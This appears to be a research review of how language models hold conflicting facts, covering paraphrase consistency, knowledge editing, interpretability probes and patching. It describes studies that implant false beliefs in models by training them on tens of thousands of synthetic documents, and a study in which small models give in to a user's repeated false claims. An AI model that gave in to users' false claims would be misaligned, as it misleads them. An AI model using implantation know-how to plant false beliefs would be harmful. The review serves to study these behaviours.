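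A more dramatic result is weaker evidence about stored versions. When false statements had replaced all the true ones, corrected models favoured the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but picked the right card on only 10.8% of boards, below the 12.5% expected by chance. Models with a truthful history scored 88.4% after the same correction. The models with a false history had apparently lost the ability to answer membership questions rather than reverted to the false capital. They chose the false card on only 25 of 825 boards, and they answered "true" about half the time whether or not it was correct, even on questions for which both capitals implied the same answer.

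### A story that outlasts its number

Tian and Rizoiu also studied a claim that, unlike one about a capital, has several parts that can be wrong. It came from Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police reported that 183 people in New South Wales faced legal action over the fires, 24 of whom were charged over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. The posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. The researchers trained copies of a Qwen model on the posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text, then asked each copy for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

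Models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three after the corrected posts and one after neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure of 183, while others gave numbers such as 13 or 133. In separate questions about the count itself, answers of exactly 183 fell from 22 of 48 early in training to three of 48 late in training. Most of the 183s became 133s, and the true figure did not return. As a result, decisions that depended on whether the count exceeded 50 or 100 did not improve, and the number of wrong decisions rose slightly, from 78 to 86 of 96. Neutral training also led to 68 wrong decisions, so the posts caused only some of the errors.

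The researchers then rewrote the passages to vary the number and the legal wording separately. After training on passages about arson arrests, the model falsely claimed there were arrests in 58.3% of answers when the passages gave the correct figure of 24, and in 66.7% when they gave 183. When the passages combined 183 with the correct wording about charges, the model never claimed there were arrests, but it repeated the number in 41.7% of answers. A model can therefore adopt one part of a false account without the rest. After training on a false biography of Mira Halden, it might fail to name University B but still say she studied abroad.

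### Plausibility and the number of documents

The false capitals came from only five sentence templates in the smaller Qwen models, so the models saw each claim in a narrow set of forms. *Believe It or Not* used much richer material. In most of its experiments, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 varied documents, all written as though one detailed false account were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared 24 false claims in four groups:

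| Group | Example of a false claim |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's knowledge ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Events before the model's knowledge ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

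The researchers tested whether a model would use a false claim without being asked about it. One model had learned the false claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. Its tasks included writing code for a smart oven, explaining safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models generally applied the false claims in such tasks, although egregious ones carried over less well.

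Other tests challenged the model on the false claims. The researchers told it that its recent training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that repeated the claim, or had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The model maintained most claims but gave up the egregious ones more easily. For comparison, the researchers put the false claim in the prompt of a model that had not been trained on it. That model used the claim in ordinary tasks but often abandoned it when challenged, as one would expect if its original knowledge had stayed intact.

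In a comparison of sets of 500 to 40,000 documents, the model usually began to give the false version instead of the true one at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. By 10,000, it gave the false version in most answers to direct questions about the more plausible claims, while false answers about egregious claims kept becoming more common as documents were added. The variety of documents also mattered more for egregious claims. With the amount of training held constant, reducing the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered the rate of false answers on one egregious claim from 80% to 50%.

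The best predictor of success was the probability that the model gave to the false option before training, which accounted for roughly 60% of the variation on most tests. The model's own rating of the claim's plausibility predicted much less. In effect, a well-established truth behaves like a large existing majority that the new documents must outweigh. Changing the documents' apparent credibility, by replacing the people and institutions in them with famous ones, invented ones, or none, had no clear effect. No rival documents in the same training supported the truth, which may explain why this result differs from the preference for newspaper style over novels.

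When the researchers made the documents more varied but kept the total at 40,000, answers to direct questions barely changed, but models applied the claim much more reliably in indirect tasks. This may help explain why models taught false capitals in short, repetitive sentences so often failed to use those capitals in the card game.

Even training on 40,000 documents did not always remove what a model already knew. In one example, a Qwen model acknowledged while reasoning that 350°F was common advice for cakes, then recommended 450°F. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

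### Stating an answer and recognising one

The physics example suggests that models might state one version while still recognising the other. *The Future of Facts* tested this on invented facts. The researchers taught 150 of them to eight models, using ten paraphrases of each, then replaced the answer in every paraphrase and continued training. The models began to state the new answer and almost completely stopped stating the old one. But when asked whether each answer was correct, they said yes to both. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state.

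If the training documents had first placed Halden at University A and then at University B, such a model would name only University B when asked where she studied. But it would confirm either university if a user suggested it.

But recognizing an answer requires less than recalling it. The same models learned to verify facts before they could state them, and they retained the ability to verify better than the ability to state when training moved on to unrelated material. A weak memory of the old answer may therefore be enough to produce a "yes". A model can also accept both answers without representing that they conflict. Nothing in the new sentences indicated that the old answer no longer held. Other experiments provide this information with labels that mark a claim's version.

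A similar effect appears in large commercial models. The researchers asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a song had held a certain position on the Billboard Hot 100 in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a wrong song if it had held that position in a neighbouring week than if it was another song from the top ten. The models may have stored several answers to the same question, or the right answers with imprecise dates.

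### Two stored versions, or one that transfers poorly

When a model names Berlin in one form of question and Paris in another, it may hold both versions, or the new version may not transfer to forms that differ from the training sentences. Such failures are common even when the training data contains no contradiction. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts in their usual direction but 74% in reverse. The models it tested did not generally do worse on reverse questions when they only had to pick the answer from a list.

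Retrieving a fact through a particular form of question also seems to be a separate skill from learning it. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), all models read the same plain statements about new capitals. Models that had earlier practised certain forms of request on other facts were much better at retrieving the new capitals in those forms, even if the practice answers had been wrong. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) reports that even in models trained to answer in both directions, the internal representations of a fact and its reverse stayed far apart, which suggests that the models store the two separately.

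Poor transfer can explain why Berlin is missing from a reverse lookup, but not why the correct answer appears there. In the experiment with 800 false statements, the correct answer could only have come from pretraining, so the model must still store it. The two explanations are therefore compatible. False training adds a false version that the model uses for some forms of question, and the model still uses the old version for others. In the smaller Qwen models, the nearly even preferences suggest that the two versions also compete within a single form of question.

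Knowledge editing, which changes a fact directly in the weights, gives mixed evidence on whether the old version survives. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered the original answer for 80.07% of edited facts by changing only the input. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) also found that edited models returned to their original answers in some contexts. But *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited models rarely returned to the true answer during further training and usually produced a related term instead. In an example from *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), a model's answer had been edited from Paris to Philadelphia, and when further training erased the edit, the model answered London. An old answer can therefore be recoverable even if the model doesn't return to it when the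 edit is erased. Editing changes specific weights, so training on documents may not leave the same traces.

A model could also keep the old version by repeating the false claim while internally marking it as false. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for such a signal in Qwen3-8B. They translated intermediate activations into words and measured how strongly terms such as "wrong" and "incorrect" appeared. Models trained on documents about one false claim showed this signal for other false claims, but not for the one they had learned. The method could miss a signal that does not correspond to such words. Probes in *Believe It or Not* could still distinguish most implanted falsehoods from true statements, although not the most plausible ones. This difference may reflect the unusual style of the training documents rather than a record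 that the claims were false.

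## Where competing answers are found inside the network

So far the evidence has come mostly from models' answers and the probabilities models assign to them. Researchers can also read a network's intermediate results while it processes a question, then alter them to see whether the answer changes.

### Reading and changing an unfinished answer

A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, an open model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, has 48. For each token the network keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it in two steps:

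h<sub>next</sub> = h + attention output + MLP output

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. It consists of small units called attention heads that work in parallel, 25 per layer in GPT-2 XL. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's list of numbers separately. Earlier research links MLPs to the recall of facts. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

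The logit lens applies that output matrix before the final layer. After the words "Mira Halden studied at University", a researcher can convert the residual stream from layer 30 into probabilities as though the network ended there. If "A" has a probability of 0.1 before a layer's attention step and 0.3 after it, the researcher attributes the increase of 0.2 to that step. The most probable token at layer 30 may still change by layer 48. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that the lens shows what information a layer contains, but the model may not use that information.

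To test whether a component affects the model's answer, researchers have to intervene in the computation. In activation patching, they record a component's output on one prompt and substitute it while the model processes another. For example, they might record an attention head's output on a sentence about a second economist, who undisputedly went to University A, and insert it while the model processes the sentence about Halden. If the model's answer for Halden switches from B to A, the head influences the choice.

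The inserted output also carries information about the other economist, which adds noise. Cross-model patching avoids this by using a twin model that learned only the University A version of Halden's biography. The twin processes the same sentence about her, and the output of one of its components replaces the output of the matching component in the original model. Zero ablation is a cruder method that sets a component's output to zero.

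### Two biographies for each person

Pham and colleagues used all of these techniques on GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B. They continued each model's pretraining on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two conflicting biographies. The universities and companies had random names such as "Ukopnwm", so the models' earlier training did not favor either version. They trained the twin models on one biography of each person. They also ran a harder test with real facts from the DynamicQA dataset.

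Each prompt was a biography cut off just before the two versions diverged. In GPT-2 XL, the researchers used the logit lens to measure entropy, which is 0 when one answer is certain and 0.69 when two are equally likely. Entropy fell in both the conflicted model and its twin until about layer 40, then rose only in the conflicted model. The other three models showed a similar pattern. The effect of the second biography therefore appears in the late layers, near the output.

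The paper's appendix also gives evidence on whether GPT-2 XL kept both versions. Across people, the first version's probability was on average only 0.017 higher than the second's, so neither had an overall advantage. The average size of the gap, regardless of which version was more probable, was 0.27. If the two answers shared all the probability, that would be a split of about 0.64 to 0.36. The gap would be zero if the model matched the versions' frequencies, since each appeared in one biography, and near 1 if it had collapsed onto one version. Some people could have had very large gaps, but most could not. For two other wordings of the prompt, the average gap was about 0.36.

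The second version was the top answer for roughly 490 to 500 of the 1,000 people, depending on the model. In these cases, Pham and colleagues tried to switch the answer to the first version. They used four methods: patching one layer's attention output, zeroing the 30 heads that contributed most to the second version, replacing those heads' outputs with the twin's, and amplifying fivefold the 30 heads that contributed most to the first version. Each cell gives the percentage of answers switched for invented people, then for real facts.

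| Model | Best single layer patched | 30 heads zeroed | 30 heads patched from twin | 30 heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4 / 14.1 | 64.6 / 43.4 | 68.1 / 47.8 | 96.0 / 77.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.9 / 42.5 | 43.2 / 46.2 | 80.5 / 52.6 | 91.5 / 57.3 |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5 / 30.3 | 47.6 / 51.6 | 97.8 / 61.1 | 99.4 / 68.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6 / 27.4 | 42.5 / 33.1 | 92.1 / 35.4 | 83.9 / 48.3 |

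The best layer was always among the last few. Real facts were harder to switch by every method except zeroing, which did slightly better on them in two models. Pham and colleagues suggest that real facts were harder because the original training text contained both answers in uncontrolled amounts. GPT-2 XL scored low partly because it has 1,200 attention heads, so 30 is a small fraction. Patching more heads raised its success rate steeply.

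High success rates are less impressive when the model starts out almost evenly split between two answers, because a small change can then switch its choice. Patching randomly chosen heads switched fewer answers, so the choice of heads did matter. But the rates measure how easily the answer can be switched, and they don't show that a particular head stores University B.

### The search for a shared conflict circuit

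A circuit is a group of components that together carry out a task. If a network has a circuit for handling contradictions, the heads that mattered for Halden should also matter for other people with two biographies. Pham and colleagues therefore looked for heads that ranked among the top 30 for at least half of the 1,000 people and patched only those.

| Model | Shared heads found | Switched, invented people | Switched, real facts |
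|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5 | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27 | 46.9% | 29.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 14 | 33.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24 | 51.5% | 14.2% |

The comparison is fairest in Llama, because its 27 shared heads are almost as many as the 30 chosen separately for each person. Patching the shared heads switched 46.9% of the invented cases, compared with 80.5% for the individually chosen heads. GPT-2 XL's result is weak evidence, because patching five of 1,200 heads would be unlikely to do much in any case.

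Pham and colleagues propose that separate circuits retrieve the conflicting pieces of knowledge, and that the circuit the prompt activates most strongly determines the answer. On this account, University A and University B each have their own route to the output, and no component has to detect the conflict. They call the evidence suggestive. Their search was coarse, and a finer method might still find a shared circuit. In Qwen3-4B, attention heads shared across many people were enough to switch the answer in half of the invented cases, so the routes are unlikely to be entirely specific to each fact.

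The routes for the two answers are also not fully separate. When the researchers discarded every head that contributed strongly to both versions, an average of 7 to 14 of the 30 remained for invented people and 5 to 11 for real facts. Zeroing only these specialised heads switched the answer in 99.4% of OPT's invented cases, up from 47.6%, and roughly doubled the rate in Llama and Qwen. It didn't help with real facts in any of the four models. Most of the influential heads seem to promote both answers, so "separate pathways" describes the artificial biographies better than it describes real knowledge.

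### One head, two kinds of information

Earlier work, summarised in *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), traced the outcome of context-memory conflicts to "memory heads" that promote the remembered answer and "context heads" that promote the one in the prompt. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) showed in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that the same head can promote either answer.

Researchers asked Gemma 2B about capital cities in prompts that contained either one false sentence or a coherent paragraph arguing for the false answer. They then removed attention heads one at a time and ranked them by how much removal raised the probability of the false answer in the single-sentence prompts. Two of the top four heads had the opposite effect with the paragraph, because a head's contribution depends on what earlier layers pass to it. Removing one of these two raised the probability of the false capital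 by 0.13 with the single sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph.

Interventions are also hard to combine, because removing one head changes the input to later heads, which may then behave differently from when the researchers tested them alone. With a misleading paragraph in the prompt, the model gave the correct capital a probability of 0.03. Removing the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

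Li, Chen and Tong designed a method, JuICE ("Just Run Twice"), to get around this. They first select heads that have the desired effect in every type of conflict. They then run the model once on the prompt without interference and record those heads' outputs. On a second run, they add scaled copies of the recorded outputs. Because the copies come from the undisturbed run, the other interventions cannot distort them.

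Across six subjects, Gemma answered only 0.2% of questions correctly when a coherent paragraph contradicted its memory. JuICE raised this to 73.4%, so the remembered answers were still recoverable. A version of JuICE that ran the model only once reached 52.7%.

The researchers chose the heads using only four examples, all about capitals, and the same heads then worked for athletes, authors and companies. Pham and colleagues, by contrast, failed to find a shared circuit. One possible reason for the difference is that a context-memory conflict is always between the same two operations, copying from the prompt and recalling from the weights. The model recalls both of Halden's universities from its weights, so there may be no general difference between them that a shared set of heads could use.

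Li, Chen and Tong also worked out how training could produce a head with two roles. Their simplified transformer has two layers with one head each. It learns to recall a fact about a subject and to copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The second head can do both jobs. When a prompt calls for both at once, the model gives the remembered answer if

e<sup>C<sub>2</sub></sup> C<sub>4</sub> > e<sup>C<sub>1</sub></sup> C<sub>3</sub>

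and the copied answer otherwise. C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub> set how strongly the head attends to the word it could copy and to the subject of the fact. C<sub>3</sub> and C<sub>4</sub> set how strongly it turns each into an output. The model picks a winner by comparing strengths, without any step that checks whether the answers agree. This resembles Pham and colleagues' proposal, though the proof that training can produce such a head assumes a simpler form of attention and a first layer that has already learned its part.

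### Whether the network registers the disagreement

A network that holds two answers might also hold the information that they conflict, and there is evidence that it does when the answers come from documents in a prompt. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to distinguish prompts whose documents conflicted from prompts whose documents agreed. They scored each probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random conflicting example above a random consistent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

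For most of the six kinds of conflict studied, the score exceeded 0.85 in the middle to late layers. Conflicts about time and shared names became detectable earliest, and those that required reasoning or knowledge of the world came later. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports a similar separation for context-memory conflicts, with a model's internal states falling into two groups depending on whether a statement in the prompt agreed with the model's memory.

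The model made poor use of this information. When documents described different people with the same name, the first document accounted for 69.0% of the measured influence on Llama's summary. The model's internal state for the combined documents was also biased towards the first one at every layer. The probe results show only that a classifier can extract the information, though Yang and colleagues describe them as latent awareness. GPT-5 wrote some of the conflicting evidence in their dataset, so differences in writing style may also have helped the probe.

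The closest equivalent study of conflicts that come from training had a negative result. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied four base models on 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a new head of government or chief executive. They looked for cases where a model preferred the old name when asked who holds the post, but the new name when the question included a date. Such cases made up 4.1% to 10.3% of the records for which a model could produce the new name at all.

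At a single upper layer, researchers replaced the internal state at the end of the undated question with the one from the dated question, which switched 72% to 85% of these answers. Both names were therefore available in the weights from ordinary pretraining. But a probe trained to detect the conflicts from the undated question alone scored between 0.47 and 0.66, close to guessing.

This is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that models keep a record of disagreement. The probe had to find cases in which the model preferred the old name. If a model had stored both names but preferred the new one, the case counted as free of conflict, even though its training text was just as contradictory. There were also few positive examples. The smallest model had only 101 before the researchers set some aside for testing.

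Other probes have found related signals. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect facts that had changed after a model's training ended, and scored 0.83 to 0.95. They gave the same questions to pairs of models with different cut-off dates, and the probe responded to the model whose training ended before the change. Text written before a change normally can't report it, so this signal indicates that an answer may be out of date and does not require two competing claims. *MuLan* (2024) found that probes could separate facts that tend to change from facts that don't. Detecting that a kind of fact tends to change, such as who is prime minister, is different from detecting that sources disagree about a particular fact, such as Halden's degree.

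Pham and colleagues' models would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train a probe on some of the invented people and check whether it can identify which of the others have conflicting biographies. None of these studies reports this test. Even a successful probe might only detect that two answers have similar probabilities. To rule that out, it would have to work for people where the model gives nearly all the probability to the majority version.

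### What the location of a conflict does and does not explain

The evidence for late layers depends partly on the logit lens. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but is unreliable on several other model families. In OPT-125M, a small relative of the OPT model that Pham and colleagues used, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. Pham and colleagues found some influential heads in the first layer of OPT and Llama, and caution that the lens is least trustworthy there.

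Belrose and colleagues proposed a correction, the tuned lens, which applies a separate learned translation to each layer before the output matrix. The translations are trained to match the model's final output, so they can hide intermediate steps, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

The change in the last layers of Pham and colleagues' models may also be normal for any answer, with or without a conflict. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, applied the tuned lens to five models on 11 multiple-choice datasets. The chosen answer's probability jumped at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong, though wrong answers levelled off at a lower probability.

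Patching doesn't depend on the lens, but it has its own bias towards the end of the network. By the last layers, the stream at the final token already contains most of the answer, so replacing it there comes close to copying the answer across. Hossain and colleagues found that patching layer 3 of Mistral 7B switched only 1% of answers. Adding the average change that a date produces to that same layer switched 45.1%, compared with 32.4% when they added it at the layer where patching worked best. A high patching score therefore doesn't identify the only place where the choice can change, let alone the place where the facts are stored.

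The two answers may well be stored in the MLPs, which Pham and colleagues largely left out of their interventions. Late attention heads could be carrying forward answers that MLPs retrieved earlier. If so, the experiments showed where University A and University B compete, but not where either answer is stored.

The conflicts also differed from those in ordinary pretraining. Pham and colleagues added them to already trained models of at most 4 billion parameters, and trained GPT-2 XL on the biographies for 40 epochs. In ordinary pretraining data, the two versions appear in different wordings, unequal numbers and separate contexts, often years apart. The lower success rates on real facts suggest that these differences matter. Experiments on such small models also cannot show how a much larger model would store the same two answers.

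## Answers that change with the wording of the question

For years, researchers have measured intra-memory conflict in the behavioural sense by rewording questions and checking whether existing models change their answers. They know far less about what causes it, and contradictory training text is only one possible cause.

### ParaRel and the early measurements

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a set of 328 fill-in-the-blank sentence patterns covering 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace or the network that first showed a television series. "Homeland originally aired on" and "Homeland premiered on" should be completed with the same network. The researchers tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, families of small transformers that learn by filling in hidden words anywhere in a sentence rather than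 by predicting the next token.

Their measure of paraphrase consistency compares wordings in pairs. A relation with n wordings gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs for each subject, and the score is the share of pairs in which the model's top answer is the same, whether or not it is correct. If the model answered University A to three wordings of a question about Halden and University B to a fourth, three of the six pairs would agree, for a score of 50%.

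The most consistent model, BERT-large, scored 61.1% for consistency, even though it only had to choose from a list of possible answers for each relation. It gave the right answer to the standard wording for 48.1% of facts, but to every wording for only 29.5%. Consistency was 92% for questions about capitals and 44% for questions about ownership. The model correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with Amsterdam, but completed "Adriaan Pauw is native to" with Madagascar.

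Elazar and colleagues then tried to train BERT-base to be more consistent by adding a penalty for differences between wordings:

consistency loss = Σ<sub>pairs</sub> [D<sub>KL</sub>(Q<sub>n</sub> ‖ Q<sub>m</sub>) + D<sub>KL</sub>(Q<sub>m</sub> ‖ Q<sub>n</sub>)]

Q<sub>n</sub> and Q<sub>m</sub> are the model's probabilities for the possible answers under wordings n and m, and D<sub>KL</sub> is the KL divergence between them. Training with the penalty on three relations raised consistency on 25 others from 58.2% to 64.0%. Extra training on the same sentences without the penalty raised it to 60.9%, so the penalty accounted for about half of the gain. Training with the penalty but without the ordinary training loss raised consistency to 80.8% but lowered accuracy from 45.6% to 16.9%.

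A model can therefore be highly consistent without knowing the answers. A program that always names the most common answer for a relation scores 100% on consistency, and so would a model with majority collapse. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025), a study of questions about cause and effect, models gave consistent answers across paraphrases for 60% to 75% of questions, but those answers were mostly wrong.

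Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, extended ParaRel to 46 languages, mostly by machine translation. They compared rewordings within each language, and both of the multilingual models they tested had an average consistency of 0.43. (Whether a model gives the same answer in two languages is a separate question.)

Larger models are somewhat more consistent across wordings. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) found in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency of Language Models* that consistency rose from 0.67 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to 0.71 in the 65-billion-parameter version. Atlas-base, a model with only 330 million parameters that answers from 20 retrieved passages, scored 0.74. When the researchers gave it the same relevant passages for every wording, its score rose to 0.79.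 The remaining disagreement can't come from retrieving different documents, so the wording must still affect how the model uses those passages.

### Stable scores that hide unstable answers

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and the Qwen3 family. The questions came from two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two mathematical ones, GSM8K and MATH-500. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote each question several times, sometimes in a particular tone such as formal or casual. Automatic checks discarded rewordings that were too similar to the original or that changed its meaning.

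The researchers marked each factual answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Their mismatch rate is the share of questions where the mark for the original wording differs from the most common mark across all wordings.

| Model | TruthfulQA accuracy, original wording | TruthfulQA accuracy, most common result | TruthfulQA mismatch rate | GSM8K mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 3.1% |
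| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 56.3% | 16.4% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.2% | 62.4% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.8% | 28.8% | 17.2% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 11.4% |

Qwen3 1.7B's result changed on almost a quarter of the questions when the wording changed, but its accuracy stayed the same because the gains and losses cancelled out. The highest rate of change in the study was 23.3%, for the smallest Qwen3 model on MATH-500. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were generally more stable. None of the 13 models tested is among the leading models of late 2026, so current rates may be lower.

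A mismatch can mean that a model answered under one wording and declined under another, rather than that it gave two different facts. On SimpleQA, Qwen3 1.7B had a mismatch rate of 21.8%, but it was correct on only 1.1% of the original questions and on 0.6% when scored by the most common result across wordings. Correct answers can therefore be involved in at most 1.7 percentage points of the mismatches. In the rest, at least 20.1 points, the model gave a wrong answer under one wording and declined under another.

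Some of the rewordings may also have changed the question's meaning. Faghih and colleagues had people check about 1,250 pairs, and their judgements agreed with the automatic checks in 92.4% of cases for GSM8K and 98.0% for TruthfulQA. With an average of 8.4 rewordings per GSM8K question, an error rate of 7.6% would leave about half of the questions with at least one faulty version. The paper also reports the share of questions with any disagreement, which is therefore hard to interpret for GSM8K. The mismatch rate is less affected because one faulty version rarely changes the most common result. It also changed little when the researchers required a second model to approve each rewording.

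### When the user's wording pushes towards a false answer

In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) studied what happens when a user insists on a false answer. They use "collapse" to mean that the model accepts the user's claim, which is unrelated to majority collapse. They counted a model as knowing a fact only if it answered both the original question and a paraphrase correctly. Eight small open models passed this test on 1.5% to 20.9% of 1,500 questions.

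A simulated user then contradicted the model for up to four turns. Llama 3.2 3B accepted the false answer in 300 of 313 cases, and Qwen 3.5 9B in 159 of 287. In a separate test with a single contradiction, 12 alternatives to the standard wording lowered the acceptance rate by an average of 13 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. For Qwen 3.5 4B, the effect of individual wordings ranged from a 22.2-point decrease to an 8.3-point increase.

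After Llama 3.2 3B accepted a false answer, it could usually still give the true one if the conversation was removed from its prompt. In 46 such cases, it answered the original question correctly 16 times with the whole conversation in its prompt, and 42 times when the researchers replaced the conversation with the question and a neutral acknowledgement. Rewording the final question had less effect. In another 47 cases, Llama was correct 24 times with the original wording and 29 times with a new one, a difference that could easily be chance.

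The false claims came from the user, so these are context-memory conflicts. Dutta and colleagues did not examine how the models store facts, and their results can't show whether conflicting claims in the training data made a model easier to sway.

### Rival explanations for unstable answers

Contradictory training text competes with at least four other explanations, each of which makes different predictions:

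| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Contradictory training text | Contested facts are less stable than equally common uncontested ones, and the alternative answer is usually the rival claim |
| Weak retrieval | Facts that appear rarely, or in only one wording, are the least stable, and the wrong answers are scattered |
| Word co-occurrence | Answers follow the words that most often appear near a name or phrase, even if no document makes the claim |
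| Prompt format | Punctuation or clumsy grammar changes answers to uncontested questions too |
| Sampling noise | Repeating the same wording causes as much variation as rewording, and greedy decoding removes it |

Sampling noise is the easiest explanation to rule out. ParaRel scores only the top answer, and Faghih and colleagues used deterministic decoding. But even greedy decoding can give different answers under different technical settings. Dutta and colleagues repeated 276 requests three times each within one run and got identical output every time. Llama 3.2 3B answered 16 of the 46 questions correctly in that run, but only 7 in an earlier run with slightly different technical settings.

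Prompt format has some effect on consistency. When Fierro and Søgaard removed the full stop from the end of each sentence, English BERT's consistency fell from 0.57 to 0.53, while multilingual BERT's consistency in Chinese rose from 0.46 to 0.51. Hagström and colleagues found that awkward wording, such as "died at Edinburgh", affected consistency in all the models they tested. They also note that some relations list both a place and a larger region containing it as possible answers. A model that answers "Glasgow" to one wording and "Scotland" to another then counts as inconsistent, although both answers can be true.

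Training documents are unlikely to contain conflicting answers to an ordinary school word problem, yet mismatch rates on the mathematical benchmark GSM8K reached 17.7%. Wording can therefore change a model's answers even when the training text contains no contradiction. But solving a problem is different from recalling a fact, so this result doesn't show how much of the instability on factual questions also arises without contradictions.

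There is strong experimental evidence that a model can fail to retrieve a fact that was in its training data. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) tested models that were trained on invented biographies and then trained to answer questions about some of the people. When each person had only one biography, the models correctly answered 9.7% of questions about the others. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, they correctly answered 96.6%. The biographies did not contradict each other, so the failures came from how the text presented the facts. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found a related effect, that models treat two logically equivalent statements differently depending on how often the people or things in them appear in the training text.

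Faghih and colleagues also interpret their results as a retrieval problem, because models that failed on the original wording often answered at least one other wording correctly. But contradictory training text could also cause this. A model that had learned both of Halden's universities might name the right one for only some wordings. The wrong answers could distinguish the two explanations, because they should usually be University B if the cause is a contradiction. However, the factual results don't include what the wrong answers were, only whether each answer was correct, incorrect or not attempted.

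### Counting words in the training text

The most direct attempt to connect unstable answers to training data concerns how often words appear near each other. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) covers 32 models trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, which the researchers could search. For example, a model might say Barack Obama was born in Chicago, rather than Honolulu, if his name appears most often near "Chicago" in the training data.

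The researchers compared closely matched cases, such as the place mentioned most often alongside a person and the one mentioned second most often, because retraining a model for every change in the text would have been too expensive. They then estimated how much each of three statistics raised the chance that the model would give the corresponding answer.

| Statistic that favours an answer | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
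|---|---|---|
| It appears most often with the subject, such as "Barack Obama" | 18.5 points | 5.8 points |
| It appears most often with the phrase, such as "was born in" | 12.4 points | 16.6 points |
| It appears in exactly the tested sentence | 3.0 points | 5.4 points |

The effects were close to zero in nearly all the models with random, untrained weights, as they should be. But the estimates assume that the researchers accounted for everything that influences both the text and the answers, which they acknowledge they can't test.

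A model that names whatever appears most often with the subject ignores the rest of the question, so it gives the same answer to every wording. This effect, the largest in BERT, would make answers more consistent, though often wrong. Associations between phrases and answers are more likely to make answers change with the wording, because "was born in" and "is native to" may favour different places. Memorised sentences would also do this, but their effect was small. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* likewise found that models were no more likely to choose a sentence from their training text than a paraphrase of it.

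Co-occurrence counts also don't show whether documents contradict each other. A document about Obama's work in Chicago raises the count for that city without disputing where he was born. "Halden never studied at University B" would count towards University B as much as a false statement that she did. Elazar and colleagues showed that word statistics affect answers, but they did not measure the effect of competing claims.

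### How much comes from contradictions

None of these studies traces any of the instability it measured to contradictory training text, and a search found no other study that relates changes in answers between paraphrases of a question to counts of competing claims in that text. Contradictions may well cause some of the instability.

The ParaRel study came closest to proposing a link. BERT was more consistent than RoBERTa, and Elazar and colleagues suggested that this was because BERT learned mainly from Wikipedia, while RoBERTa's other sources might have contradicted some of Wikipedia's facts or caused the model to forget them. The study did not test this explanation, and one of its results offers little support for it. A version of RoBERTa trained on a billion tokens from Wikipedia and books scored 50.6% for consistency, slightly below the 52.1% of the standard version, which was trained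 on a broader mixture. But the Wikipedia-and-books version was also trained on much less text, which could have hidden any benefit from cleaner data.

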